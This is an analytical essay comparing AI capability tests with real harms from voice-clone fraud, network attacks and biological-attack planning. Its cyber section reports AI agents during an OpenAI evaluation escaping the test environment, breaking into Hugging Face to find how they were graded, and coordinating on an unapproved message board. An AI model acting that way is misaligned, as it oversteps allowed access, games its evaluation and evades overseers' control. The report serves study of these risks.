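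American prosecutors have described a similar operation on a larger scale. ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) reports that an indictment accuses three people of stealing about $129 million in a little over a year and a half. They allegedly targeted thousands of companies, and their victims included hospital systems, a bank and a pet food company. An employee would get an email that appeared to come from the chief executive, then a phone or video call in which AI imitated the executive's voice and sometimes face, and finally instructions from someone posing as a lawyer. Prosecutors say one defendant usually played the lawyer himself, using a handwritten script. The three are awaiting extradition, and no court has yet tested the charges.

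### What the official figures count

The best official figures come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports from victims. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) is the first to have a separate category for AI, with 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses. Those losses are about 4% of the $20.9 billion reported for all internet crime in 2025, a total that had risen 26% in a year, according to the news site PPC Land.

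The biggest AI-related losses came from investment scams. Executive impersonation, the kind of fraud that hit Arup and Fideuram, falls under what the FBI calls *business email compromise*, in which criminals trick an organisation into paying them.

| Type of fraud | 2025 losses in complaints mentioning AI | All 2025 losses | Change in all losses since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632 million | $8.6 billion | +89% |
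| Business email compromise | $30 million | $3.0 billion | +3% |
| Technical support | $19 million | $2.1 billion | +131% |
| Romance and family | $19 million | $929 million | +42% |
| Government impersonation | $7 million | $798 million | +102% |

The romance and family row includes "distress" scams, in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in trouble. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to distress scams in 2025, surprisingly little for the best-known use of the technology.

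All the AI figures depend on what victims mention. A victim who doesn't realise a voice was artificial won't mention AI, so the most convincing clones are the least likely to be counted. Many people don't realise they are victims at all. In 2025 an FBI programme contacted 3,780 people who were losing money to cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% of them did not know they were being defrauded. Others know but never report it, which is why AARP, an organisation for older Americans, thinks the official totals are a fraction of the real ones.

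A ring that stole $129 million in a year and a half, as the American indictment alleges, would have taken about $86 million a year. That is nearly three times the $30 million that all victims together reported losing to AI-related business email compromise in 2025. Some of the ring's victims were outside the United States, and the periods may not match exactly, but the two figures are hard to reconcile unless the FBI's count misses most of this type of fraud.

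The count may also include cases where AI played no part. Someone who lost money to a fake "AI trading platform" would probably mention AI in the complaint, even if the scammer used none. About 74% of the AI-related losses involved cryptocurrency, so such complaints could inflate the investment figure a lot.

The FBI reads too much into these numbers. It argues that because investment scams cost over $8 billion in total, many victims must not realise how far AI was involved. That may well be true, but the total would be just as large if the other $8 billion had nothing to do with AI.

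These counts of past losses give very little basis for a projection. Forecasting AI fraud in 2030 requires a growth rate, which one year of data can't provide. Applying the 26% growth in all internet crime would assume that AI fraud grows at the same rate.

### How much would have happened anyway?

For marginal risk, the relevant figure is the money that criminals would not have stolen without AI. Let $R$ be the reported AI-related loss, $d$ the share of all AI-assisted losses that victims both report and connect with AI, and $f$ the share of AI-assisted losses that would not have happened otherwise. The marginal loss is then

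$$M = \frac{R}{d} \times f.$$

With $R$ at $893 million, the marginal loss is about $180 million if victims recognise and report half of AI-assisted losses ($d = 0.5$) and a tenth of all AI-assisted losses depended on AI ($f = 0.1$). It is about $4.5 billion if victims recognise and report only a tenth ($d = 0.1$) and half depended on AI ($f = 0.5$). Nobody has measured $d$ or $f$, so both pairs of values are guesses, and the data are compatible with either result.

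A cloned voice should be most useful for impersonating executives, yet the table shows that reported losses to business email compromise rose only 3% between 2023 and 2025, while cloning was cheap and improving. Losses to technical support scams more than doubled, but very few people who reported one mentioned AI. Companies may have improved their defences over the same period, in which case losses would have fallen without AI. Still, it seems unlikely that AI has multiplied business email compromise when total losses have barely changed.

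Investment fraud is a more likely source of harm from AI. Reported losses grew by about $4.1 billion in those two years, and complaints that mention AI account for $632 million, or at most 15% of that growth if the count is right. The FBI says that criminals use AI to produce thousands of conversations quickly, each of which looks different to its target. If these conversations account for most of the added losses, AI contributes to fraud mainly through ordinary written text rather than cloned voices.

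Business email compromise complaints that mention AI involve an average loss of $224,000, compared with $123,000 for the whole category. Voice clones might make larger thefts possible, or criminals might save them for richer targets. People who lose more might also investigate more thoroughly and discover that AI was used.

Individual cases give mixed evidence on whether these frauds depend on deepfakes. At Arup, the written message failed until the video backed it up. But Williams also describes an older ring that posed as company executives and persuaded employees to wire money for "secret" takeovers. A member of that ring received a 43-month sentence in the United States in 2018, before convincing voice clones were a cheap consumer product. The Fideuram criminals used the same story and supported it with forged documents and a second impersonated executive, so the theft might have worked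 with a good human mimic, or with no phone call at all.

### Would listening tests have predicted the losses?

For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid cloned the voices of 220 people from two recordings of each, using a commercial service that costs as little as $5 a month. One group of 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners said "same person" about 80% of the time. They rarely said so about two different people with similar voices, so they weren't just saying "same person" every time.

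Another 300 listeners heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Earlier experiments with less advanced clones had found accuracies of 70% to 80%. Results for faces vary more. Barrington and colleagues cite studies in which people did no better than chance with still portraits, did only slightly better than chance with some videos, and were right at least 80% of the time with videos of political speeches.

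Practice doesn't seem to help people much in detecting fake speech. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to artificial speech but didn't make them better at identifying it. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, listeners tended to call cheap clones human.

An accuracy of 61% sounds like partial protection, but it is nearly worthless in an office, where almost every call is genuine. Suppose one in 1,000 calls from an apparent chief executive is fake, and an employee judges voices as well as these listeners did. The employee would wrongly suspect about 33% of genuine callers, so the chance that a suspicious-sounding caller is really a fake is

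$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.608}{0.001 \times 0.608 + 0.999 \times 0.326} \approx 0.2\%.$$

That is more than 500 false alarms for every fake the employee catches. Anyone in that position would soon stop raising the alarm.

The experiments would have correctly predicted that a cloned voice could fool people, because they measure something very close to what the criminal needs, much closer than a virology quiz is to a biological attack. But they would not have predicted the size of the losses, which also depends on how many calls criminals make, how much money the victims control and how quickly banks react. The experiments also used recordings of strangers that averaged about five seconds, whereas Molesini heard what he took to be an acquaintance on a live call that he had reason to expect. Clones were somewhat easier to spot in longer and unscripted clips, so a real conversation may give a victim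 more clues, but a victim who isn't looking for them may not notice.

### Why the step to harm was short

Six conditions made it easy to turn this capability into harm:

1. The tools are cheap and easy to use.
2. The crime has no physical stage.
3. Failed attempts cost the criminal little.
4. Criminals already had the rest of the operation.
5. Victims relied on a weak check of identity.
6. The criminal can tell at once whether an attempt has worked.

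The American case shows how this kind of fraud can tolerate many failures. If "thousands" of targeted companies means between 2,000 and 9,000, then $129 million averages about $14,000 to $65,000 per company targeted, including those that paid nothing, which is far more than an email and a few phone calls cost.

The fourth condition probably did the most to speed things up. Fraud rings already had false lawyers, plausible stories, foreign bank accounts and ways to turn money into cryptocurrency. One of the three defendants in the American case had a 2008 conviction for conspiracy to commit bank fraud. Unlike the owners of the first electrified factories, fraud rings didn't have to redesign anything, because they could use cloned voices in the phone calls they were already making.

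Voice-clone fraud exploits people's habit of confirming who is calling by recognising the voice. This used to be reasonable, because few people could imitate a particular stranger well. Cheap cloning made it unreliable for everyone at once, including people who had never heard of cloning. Replacements, such as calling back on a known number, have to spread from one organisation or family to the next, so slow diffusion mostly hindered defenders rather than attackers.

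Even so, the official count gives optimists some support. Only 135 of the 24,768 complaints about business email compromise (about 0.5%) mentioned AI. If the true number were ten times higher, about 95% of these frauds would still have involved no AI. Although all six conditions favour them, most criminals may still be using older methods because those methods work.

### What each side can claim

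Pessimists are right that this case refutes any general rule that AI capability doesn't cause harm outside the laboratory. It also supports their objection to waiting for evidence before acting. Arup lost its money in 2024, and the FBI published its first annual figures on AI-related fraud in 2026. A government that required official loss statistics before acting would have waited about two years for a number that could be wrong by a factor of ten.

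Fraud is much weaker evidence about harms that lack most of the six conditions, such as a biological attack. It shows that capability can easily become harm when there are few obstacles, which optimists can accept.

They reply that the harm is bounded, and for society as a whole this seems correct. A thief can take only what the victim can send. Even the full €95 million was about 0.02% of the roughly €450 billion that Fideuram manages for its clients, and the fraud did not cause other banks to fail. A household can absorb much less. The average loss in investment complaints that mention AI is about $145,000, and the FBI programme that contacts victims of cryptocurrency fraud referred 38 of them for suicide intervention in 2025.

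Institutions have only partly adapted so far. When victims report a fraudulent transfer quickly, an FBI team asks banks to freeze the money. In 2025, banks froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion that criminals had tried to steal in 3,900 such incidents, or 58%. That is impressive for the cases the team handled, but the frozen money equals only about 3% of all reported losses, which kept rising. Fast recovery also helps companies more than families, because a bank may notice a strange transfer within two days, while someone in a long investment scam may keep paying for months.

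Institutions can adapt this way only when losses are numerous and small enough to survive. Banks can study what happened at Arup and Fideuram, change their procedures before the next call, and learn from each new theft whether the change worked. If the first serious harm is a pandemic, institutions will have had no smaller losses to learn from.

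## Do simulated network attacks predict real ones?

Network break-ins, like fraud, are common, so a large increase should eventually show up in the records. Researchers also have tests that closely resemble real break-ins. During 2026, leading models went from taking over a small practice network in some attempts to taking over a much harder one in every completed attempt. In July, AI agents broke into a real company that nobody had told them to attack. It is much less clear how far total harm from network attacks has risen.

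### What a cyber range leaves out

A *cyber range* is a simulated company network that testers let a model attack. Simpler tests check one hacking skill at a time, but on a range the model has to plan a whole attack, carry out many steps in order and recover when one fails.

Live targets are usually harder. A real company may have security staff who notice an intruder and cut off the connection, while most ranges have had nobody watching. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, also notes that its ranges don't penalize a model for setting off an alarm. A criminal who sets one off may lose weeks of work or go to prison. Testers also tend to switch off the model's safeguards against helping with hacking.

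### From a weak network to a hardened one

AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. AISI thinks the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. On average it completed 22 steps, and the next best model completed 16. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

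AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a simulated research company, and did not deliberately leave a weak route into it as it had with The Last Ones. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

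The models also treated the network as a research problem, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. They formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools.

Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack, according to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*:

- The models' cyber safeguards were off.
- Automated software protected the machines, but no person or AI was responding to intrusions.
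- One set of Windows protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- The machines ran software updates from before September 2026.
- A setup mistake let the models reach internal systems from the start, though they still had no passwords.

The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this may have helped or hindered the models, because a smaller network has fewer ways in but is easier to navigate. The models had no internet access or human help, and AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling."

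The model succeeded in all 12 of AISI's runs, but every run attacked the same network, Zero Energy. If the runs were independent, this result rules out a success rate below about 78% on that network, at 95% confidence, but it doesn't show what share of other networks the model could take over. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, used a wider range of targets, including real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones. The model solved none of the "Elite" challenges. Its scores on the three lower levels were still large gains over GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored between 14% and 17% on them.

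The missing defenders probably matter most. Suppose a security team has a 5% chance of catching an intruder in each hour. An attack that takes 42.6 hours, the median for GPT-6 Astra, would go unnoticed with probability

$$0.95^{42.6} \approx 11\%.$$

If defenders had a 5% chance of noticing an attack each hour, GPT-6.2 Astra's 15.4-hour attack would have about a 45% chance of going unnoticed. A faster model can therefore get past defenders more often even if it is no better at hiding. The 5% is only an illustration, and a faster attack might be easier to notice in any given hour. AISI hasn't yet run this test with a security team, so nobody knows the real detection rate.

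Safeguards are the other big difference from public use. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Refusals at Astra's rate would seriously hinder a long attack, which needs the model's help many times. But these safeguards protect only models that run on the developer's computers. In AISI's 2025 tests, downloadable models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones at hacking, and AISI later measured smaller gaps. If the lag stays at ten months or less, then by about July 2027 anyone will be able to download a model as capable at hacking as GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September 2026. AISI warns that its figures don't show whether downloadable models will match the most recent jumps.

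### The Hugging Face break-in

People had already used AI agents in real intrusions in 2025, but in July 2026 agents attacked a target that no person had chosen. OpenAI was testing whether its models could turn known software flaws into working attacks. The agents got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. OpenAI called it "an unprecedented cyber incident." The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*.

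Hugging Face's security team, which had its own AI agents, detected and stopped the attack. The company reported that the intruders had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials, but it found no sign that they had tampered with the public models or datasets it hosts (summarised in Paubox's *OpenAI says its AI agent drove Hugging Face breach*).

The full scale of the attack became clear weeks later, when OpenAI and two independent research firms published their investigations on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026). People had previously thought that one or two agents were responsible. About 1,200 agents had also exchanged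 more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved.

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer. Most of the incidents involved basic methods, such as reusing exposed credentials.

In April, AISI would say only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access. About three months later, another developer's agents got into a real company with a working security team. The April test didn't predict that particular attack, but it correctly showed the kind of ability that was arriving.

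GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face break-in, yet it later failed every attempt at Zero Energy, the hardest range. The unreleased model may have done most of the work in the break-in. But hundreds of agents with internet access can also try things that a single run on a closed network can't, so failure on a range is weak evidence that a model is safe to connect to the internet.

The incident also didn't require anyone with harmful intent, as harm from a capability usually does. The agents got their goal from the test, and OpenAI thought they were focused on solving it rather than on causing damage. That may be one reason the harm was small, since a criminal with the same agents would have wanted something more valuable than the answers to a test.

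### Has total harm risen?

For most of 2026, official observers saw a surge in discovered software flaws but no matching surge in attacks. Martin reported in September that software makers had been issuing security fixes at record rates since June, without a comparable rise in attacks. When the head of the NCSC warned in early November of the "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months, experts had still not seen a corresponding rise in the use of the newly discovered flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

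Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents involving software that lets AI agents run much of an attack, and attackers reportedly used one such tool against the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-backed groups use it. Security firms are also busier, and in *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response*, Jones (2026) reports a warning from Palo Alto Networks researchers that security teams will need structural changes to handle the workload.

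The NCSC gave no figure for the rise, and it counted attacks that used AI rather than all attacks. As with voice-clone fraud, some of these attackers would have broken in anyway by older means. But the NCSC also said the tools make attackers faster and more thorough, and their attacks cheaper. That would allow more attacks even if each one used only old methods.

The attacks it describes are also much cruder than what the models did on Zero Energy. They exploited no new weaknesses, the tools were easy to detect, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the incidents. Attackers mostly ran cheap downloadable models or bought access from illegal resellers. So the autumn rise is evidence that AI helps with simple attacks at scale. Any harm from the more advanced ability that AISI measured in November has probably not shown up yet.

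Annual loss figures can't yet show whether simulated attacks predict real ones. The losses in the FBI's 2025 report came mostly from fraud, and the year ended before Mythos Preview existed. Comparable figures for 2026 won't come out until 2027, and they will still omit many cases because companies that pay a ransom may not report it.

Optimists can fairly say that harm did not rise in step with capability. Network attacks are so common that a tripling would probably have been obvious within weeks, and nobody reported one between April and early November. Pessimists can reply that developers had restricted the strongest models or put safeguards on them, and that criminals needed time to build tools around weaker ones. Both points can be true, but the second explains why those months are a poor guide to a year when stronger models become available to download.

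### Two readings of the same incidents

Narayanan and Kapoor's normal-technology thesis relies on limits outside an AI system, which they thought the system could not remove by improving its own design. The agents at OpenAI got past such limits by hacking, so some critics think the incidents refute the thesis.

In September, Kapoor and Narayanan responded with an essay, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026). They write that most of the AI safety community sees a failure of alignment and expects worse incidents as agents learn to hide their reasoning, while most security practitioners see a company that skipped basic precautions and don't think the agents reached a new milestone in hacking.

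Kapoor and Narayanan side mainly with the security practitioners. They argue that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in and that OpenAI did not use adequate ones. But they don't consider the problem solved, because more capable agents will need better controls. They want more research, tools that make existing methods easy to use, and changes inside companies so that staff use them. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do.

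They concede that they were too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions, paid too little attention to risks during testing, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in a single area such as hacking. In 2025 they opposed restricting AI for the sake of network security unless the balance between attack and defence changed. They now find it plausible that AI agents will change that balance, and think there is enough evidence to justify urgent action.

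The concession about precautions weakens the thesis more than the hacking does. If safety depends on companies installing controls, a leading company's failure to install them counts against the forecast even if the controls work perfectly. But the incidents provide little evidence for or against the thesis's other main claim, that AI will take decades to transform the economy.

Kapoor and Narayanan also think the incidents support their "continuity hypothesis," since the agents' misbehaviour became public while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks. This is partly right, because the break-in caused a strong public reaction but little harm. But early warning is less dependable when people hear mainly about the agents that leave tracks and the scale of an attack is slow to emerge. Even here, the first estimate was one or two attackers, and investigators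 needed a month to find that there were about 700.

### Defenders have the same models

A model that can find software flaws for attackers can also find them for the people who fix them. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it started an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). By November, major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Installing a fix stops attackers from using that flaw.

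OpenAI argued after the July break-in that such models could help security teams find and fix weaknesses before attackers reach them. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for "broad access to AI for every defender." His company has some relevant experience, since its own AI agents helped stop the attack.

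Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, nevertheless expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term. He argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely, and that autonomous defence systems aren't mature enough to rely on. A company has to worry that a defensive agent will shut down something its customers need, whereas an attacker can risk such disruption because it would harm someone else.

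Software makers' fixes don't cover many of the weaknesses that attackers use. For example, the NCSC says attackers' tools now take minutes to find a forgotten key or an unprotected connection between programs. Each organisation has to find and fix those itself.

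## Does AI help people plan biological attacks on paper?

Biological attacks, unlike network attacks, are too rare for researchers to measure AI's effect by counting them. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports that terrorists used a biological weapon in only 36 of 209,706 attacks recorded over about 50 years, and that those 36 killed an average of 0.25 people each. Researchers have instead asked people to answer difficult biology questions or write attack plans, some with AI and some with only the internet. These studies involve no laboratory work. The early ones found little or no benefit from AI, and optimists still cite them. Newer ones find a large benefit, but expert graders keep concluding that the plans would fail.

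### The two early null results

Mouton and colleagues at RAND studied chatbots from the summer of 2023. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers, such as a doomsday cult, and wrote plans for biological attacks. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two chatbots. Each researcher could spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks.

Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). A plan's overall score was the geometric mean of its biological score $b$ and its operational score $o$, or $\sqrt{b \times o}$, so that strength in one couldn't make up for failure in the other. For example, one plan scored 4.5 for operations but 1.25 for biology, which gave it 2.37 overall.

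Teams with a chatbot scored an average of 3.30, and teams without one scored 3.52. The twelve scores give a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with AI to 0.8 points better. This is decent evidence that the chatbots of 2023 didn't turn bad plans into good ones, because even 0.8 extra points would have left the average plan with serious problems. But the study was too small to detect a gain of half a point.

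The scores also depended heavily on things other than AI. Discussion among the graders lowered scores by more than half a point on average, over twice the gap between the groups. RAND added a team skilled at getting around chatbots' safeguards, and its plan scored highest, at 5.24, though the graders didn't discuss that plan. The researchers credited the team's careful reading of scientific literature, not the chatbot. Two other added teams, which had chatbots but little experience with them or with biology, came last and third from last.

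One of the chatbots also refused so many detailed questions that its users mostly went back to searching the web. The exercise therefore partly measured the safeguards of 2023, but an attacker may be able to use a model that has none.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students on five research tasks, with or without GPT-4. The biologists who had GPT-4 used a version that didn't refuse requests. Outside experts graded the answers without knowing who had used AI. On a ten-point accuracy scale, biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant.

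That null result depended on a statistical choice. When a study makes many comparisons, some will look significant by luck, so OpenAI applied a standard correction that requires stronger evidence for each one. OpenAI noted in a footnote that if it had tested only total accuracy, the difference would have been significant. The correction reduces false alarms, but OpenAI also pointed out that in this field a missed danger may be much worse than a false alarm.

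OpenAI's study doesn't establish that GPT-4 helps experts more than students, because only the students had the ordinary version, and they spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals. Both groups used GPT-4 without web browsing. Walsh (2024) argued soon afterwards that the designs of the RAND and OpenAI studies were too limited for either to be conclusive. A year later, RAND published a paper by Brent and McKelvey that reached the opposite conclusion from its earlier study by Mouton and colleagues, but the new paper's examples are the kind of evidence that Mouton and colleagues had wanted to replace.

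### Novices who outscored experts

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), found a much larger effect. The researchers gave eight sets of questions and computer tasks to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest set. Some participants had only the internet, while others could also consult several leading models from 2025 and compare the models' answers.

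In Zhang and colleagues' study, the novices' adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, so those with AI were right roughly three and a half times as often. That is far more uplift than either of the 2024 studies found. The paper reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with AI, compared with 22.2% for expert virologists without AI. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% with the internet and 41.3% with AI, and experts scored 31.0%. Experts did better than novices with AI on a molecular biology test, scoring 32.5% against 25.3%. These comparisons are based on only ten participants, none of whom had a scientific background. The other 47 did coding and longer problem-solving tasks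 instead of these written and multiple-choice tests.

The models often scored higher alone than novices did with AI. On the molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice the score of novices using AI. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, on which novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. But some participants had found questions from that exam posted online, so the novices' higher score may not show that they improved on the models' answers.

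The novices were also bad at judging whether they were right. When they said they were 100% confident, they scored about 45% on average with AI and about 35% without it, so a would-be attacker who waited until he felt certain would still be wrong more often than not.

AI didn't help people with a long virology design task, which counts against the pessimistic view because the task was closer to planning than a multiple-choice question is. People with AI scored 53.4% and people without it scored 58.2%, a difference too small to be meaningful. However, Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper, so participants may not have needed AI to find it. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help. Neither this result nor the 4.16 figure shows whether AI is useful for planning.

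Zhang and colleagues also emphasise that 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because someone who asks a question that no safeguard was meant to block will also report no difficulty, and every technique on the Virology Capabilities Test is standard in beneficial research.

### Why better plans still contain fatal errors

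Anthropic's trials test something closer to planning. For the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic asked biologists with PhDs but no weapons expertise to write a complete protocol for producing a difficult virus by a published method. Each had 16 hours. The grading scheme listed 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail.

| Who wrote the protocols | Number of protocols | Average critical errors |
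|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than six others who had only the internet. But the best protocol had two critical errors, and ten of the twelve had at least four critical errors. The newer Opus model did worse than the older one. Its users had three days instead of four to complete their 16 hours of work, but the reversal mostly suggests that comparisons between groups of ten can be noisy.

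Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 errors would be notable. Simple arithmetic shows why a model can get much better without anyone producing a workable protocol. Suppose a writer makes $f$ of the 18 errors on average, and each error is equally likely and independent of the others. The chance of a protocol with none of them is

$$\left(1-\frac{f}{18}\right)^{18}.$$

The chance of a clean protocol is about 0.03% with an average of 6.6 errors, 0.7% with 4.3, and 15% with 1.8. An improvement from 6.6 to 4.3 would therefore barely change graders' verdicts, because a trial with twelve people would almost certainly still end without a clean protocol. Another improvement of about the same size could produce one or two clean protocols in such a trial.

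The assumption that errors are independent is probably wrong. If nearly everyone gets the same two steps wrong, the chance of an error-free protocol would stay close to zero even if the model helped fix every other error. In that case, knowing which errors remain would be more useful than the average for judging how close people are to one, but Anthropic doesn't publish those errors for security reasons.

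The kind of help that models give is also part of the explanation. More than a dozen specialists questioned Mythos Preview for Anthropic and consistently praised its ability to compress weeks of reading across several fields into one session. They also found that it favoured complicated approaches over simple ones, stated guesses as confidently as established facts, and developed a user's bad ideas instead of challenging them. Faster reading raises scores on almost any test of knowledge, but a plan also needs someone to reject the bad ideas, and a user without the right expertise can't do this for the model.

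The model did much better on a narrow problem with a checkable answer, nearly matching leading specialists on a sequence-design task from a gene-therapy company.

The results of the Mythos 5.2 exercise that Mowshowitz quotes were similarly mixed. Graders thought the model had saved more time than an earlier one, but they rated no report above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The same results would apply to Fable 5.2 if someone got past its safeguards.

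### What a verdict of "flawed" can show

A critical error is one that, in the grader's judgement, would cause someone who followed the plan exactly as written to fail. Checking a plan for these errors is more informative than a quiz score because the writer had to put all the parts together. Anthropic's automated tests alone would have given a much more alarming impression, since Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94 out of 1 on two long virology tasks.

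But attackers aren't limited to 16 hours. They could spend months on a plan, ask a second model to look for mistakes, or learn from a failed attempt. Whether a beginner could spot an error, or only someone who has done the work before, therefore matters at least as much as the number of errors. The average number of errors and a feasibility score of 3 out of 10 don't measure this.

The verdict also applies to a particular kind of user. A beginner's flawed plan doesn't show that a model would be useless to a specialist. In a second trial, Anthropic gave ten biologists Mythos Preview and 16 hours to plan something catastrophic, and graders found gaps in even the best plans. The specialists who tested the model fared better. Most worked with it towards plans they thought had only narrow gaps, though closing those gaps still took substantial outside expertise. In June, Anthropic judged that the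 later Mythos 5 fell short of the company's threshold for novel weapons but could still "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" without safeguards.

Graders can overrate or underrate a plan. For a published method, they can compare the plan with work that succeeded, but for a new idea they have only their judgement, which nobody can ethically check by experiment. One of Anthropic's specialists said that people found the model most helpful in the fields they knew least about, where they were also least able to spot its mistakes.

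Even a plan without errors wouldn't prove that an attack would work. Anthropic states that a large gap would remain between a perfect protocol and carrying it out, because the work is hard even for experts.

### The newest tests look for new ideas

Both GPT-6.2 models have OpenAI's "High" rating for biology, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Several of the newest evaluations in their system card ask whether a model can do original science. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes three exploratory ones:

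- Bio-Probe gives the model a hypothesis and the details of an experiment, and asks how likely the result is to support the hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model can't have read the answers.
- EUREKA-Bench asks the model to invent methods for predicting biological properties, and grades originality separately from accuracy.
- Sequitur Research, an outside company, had the model run several weeks of harmless laboratory work in simulation, without any human guidance after the start.

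OpenAI has not yet decided what score on the simulated laboratory would be worrying. Without a threshold set in advance, people will probably interpret any score to fit what they already believe.

In the test closest to attack planning, two leading experts in pandemic science tried to get dangerous ideas out of a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. They concluded that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation." The experts deliberately used short, open-ended prompts, as a beginner might, so the result is mildly reassuring about people who don't know what to look for. It is much weaker evidence about a specialist who already has an idea and wants help with the details.

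### Developers grade their own models

Developers pick the tests, decide what score is worrying and publish the result shortly before or after they start selling the model. When Anthropic placed Mythos Preview below its higher threshold, it announced in the same document that it would probably revise the policy containing that threshold to better match its intentions. Anyone who distrusts the company can reasonably ask whether the threshold will move whenever a model gets close to it.

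The direction of the bias is less clear. A low result lets a developer avoid expensive safeguards, but a high one advertises a powerful product. Some of the developers' choices also make a model look more dangerous. For instance, Anthropic measures uplift against the tools available in 2023, which gives a larger number than Reflection AI's method of comparing its new model with a rival that people could already download. Many developers have not run planning trials at all. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed one for Anthropic and none for six other developers, although OpenAI had published its GPT-4 study 18 months earlier.

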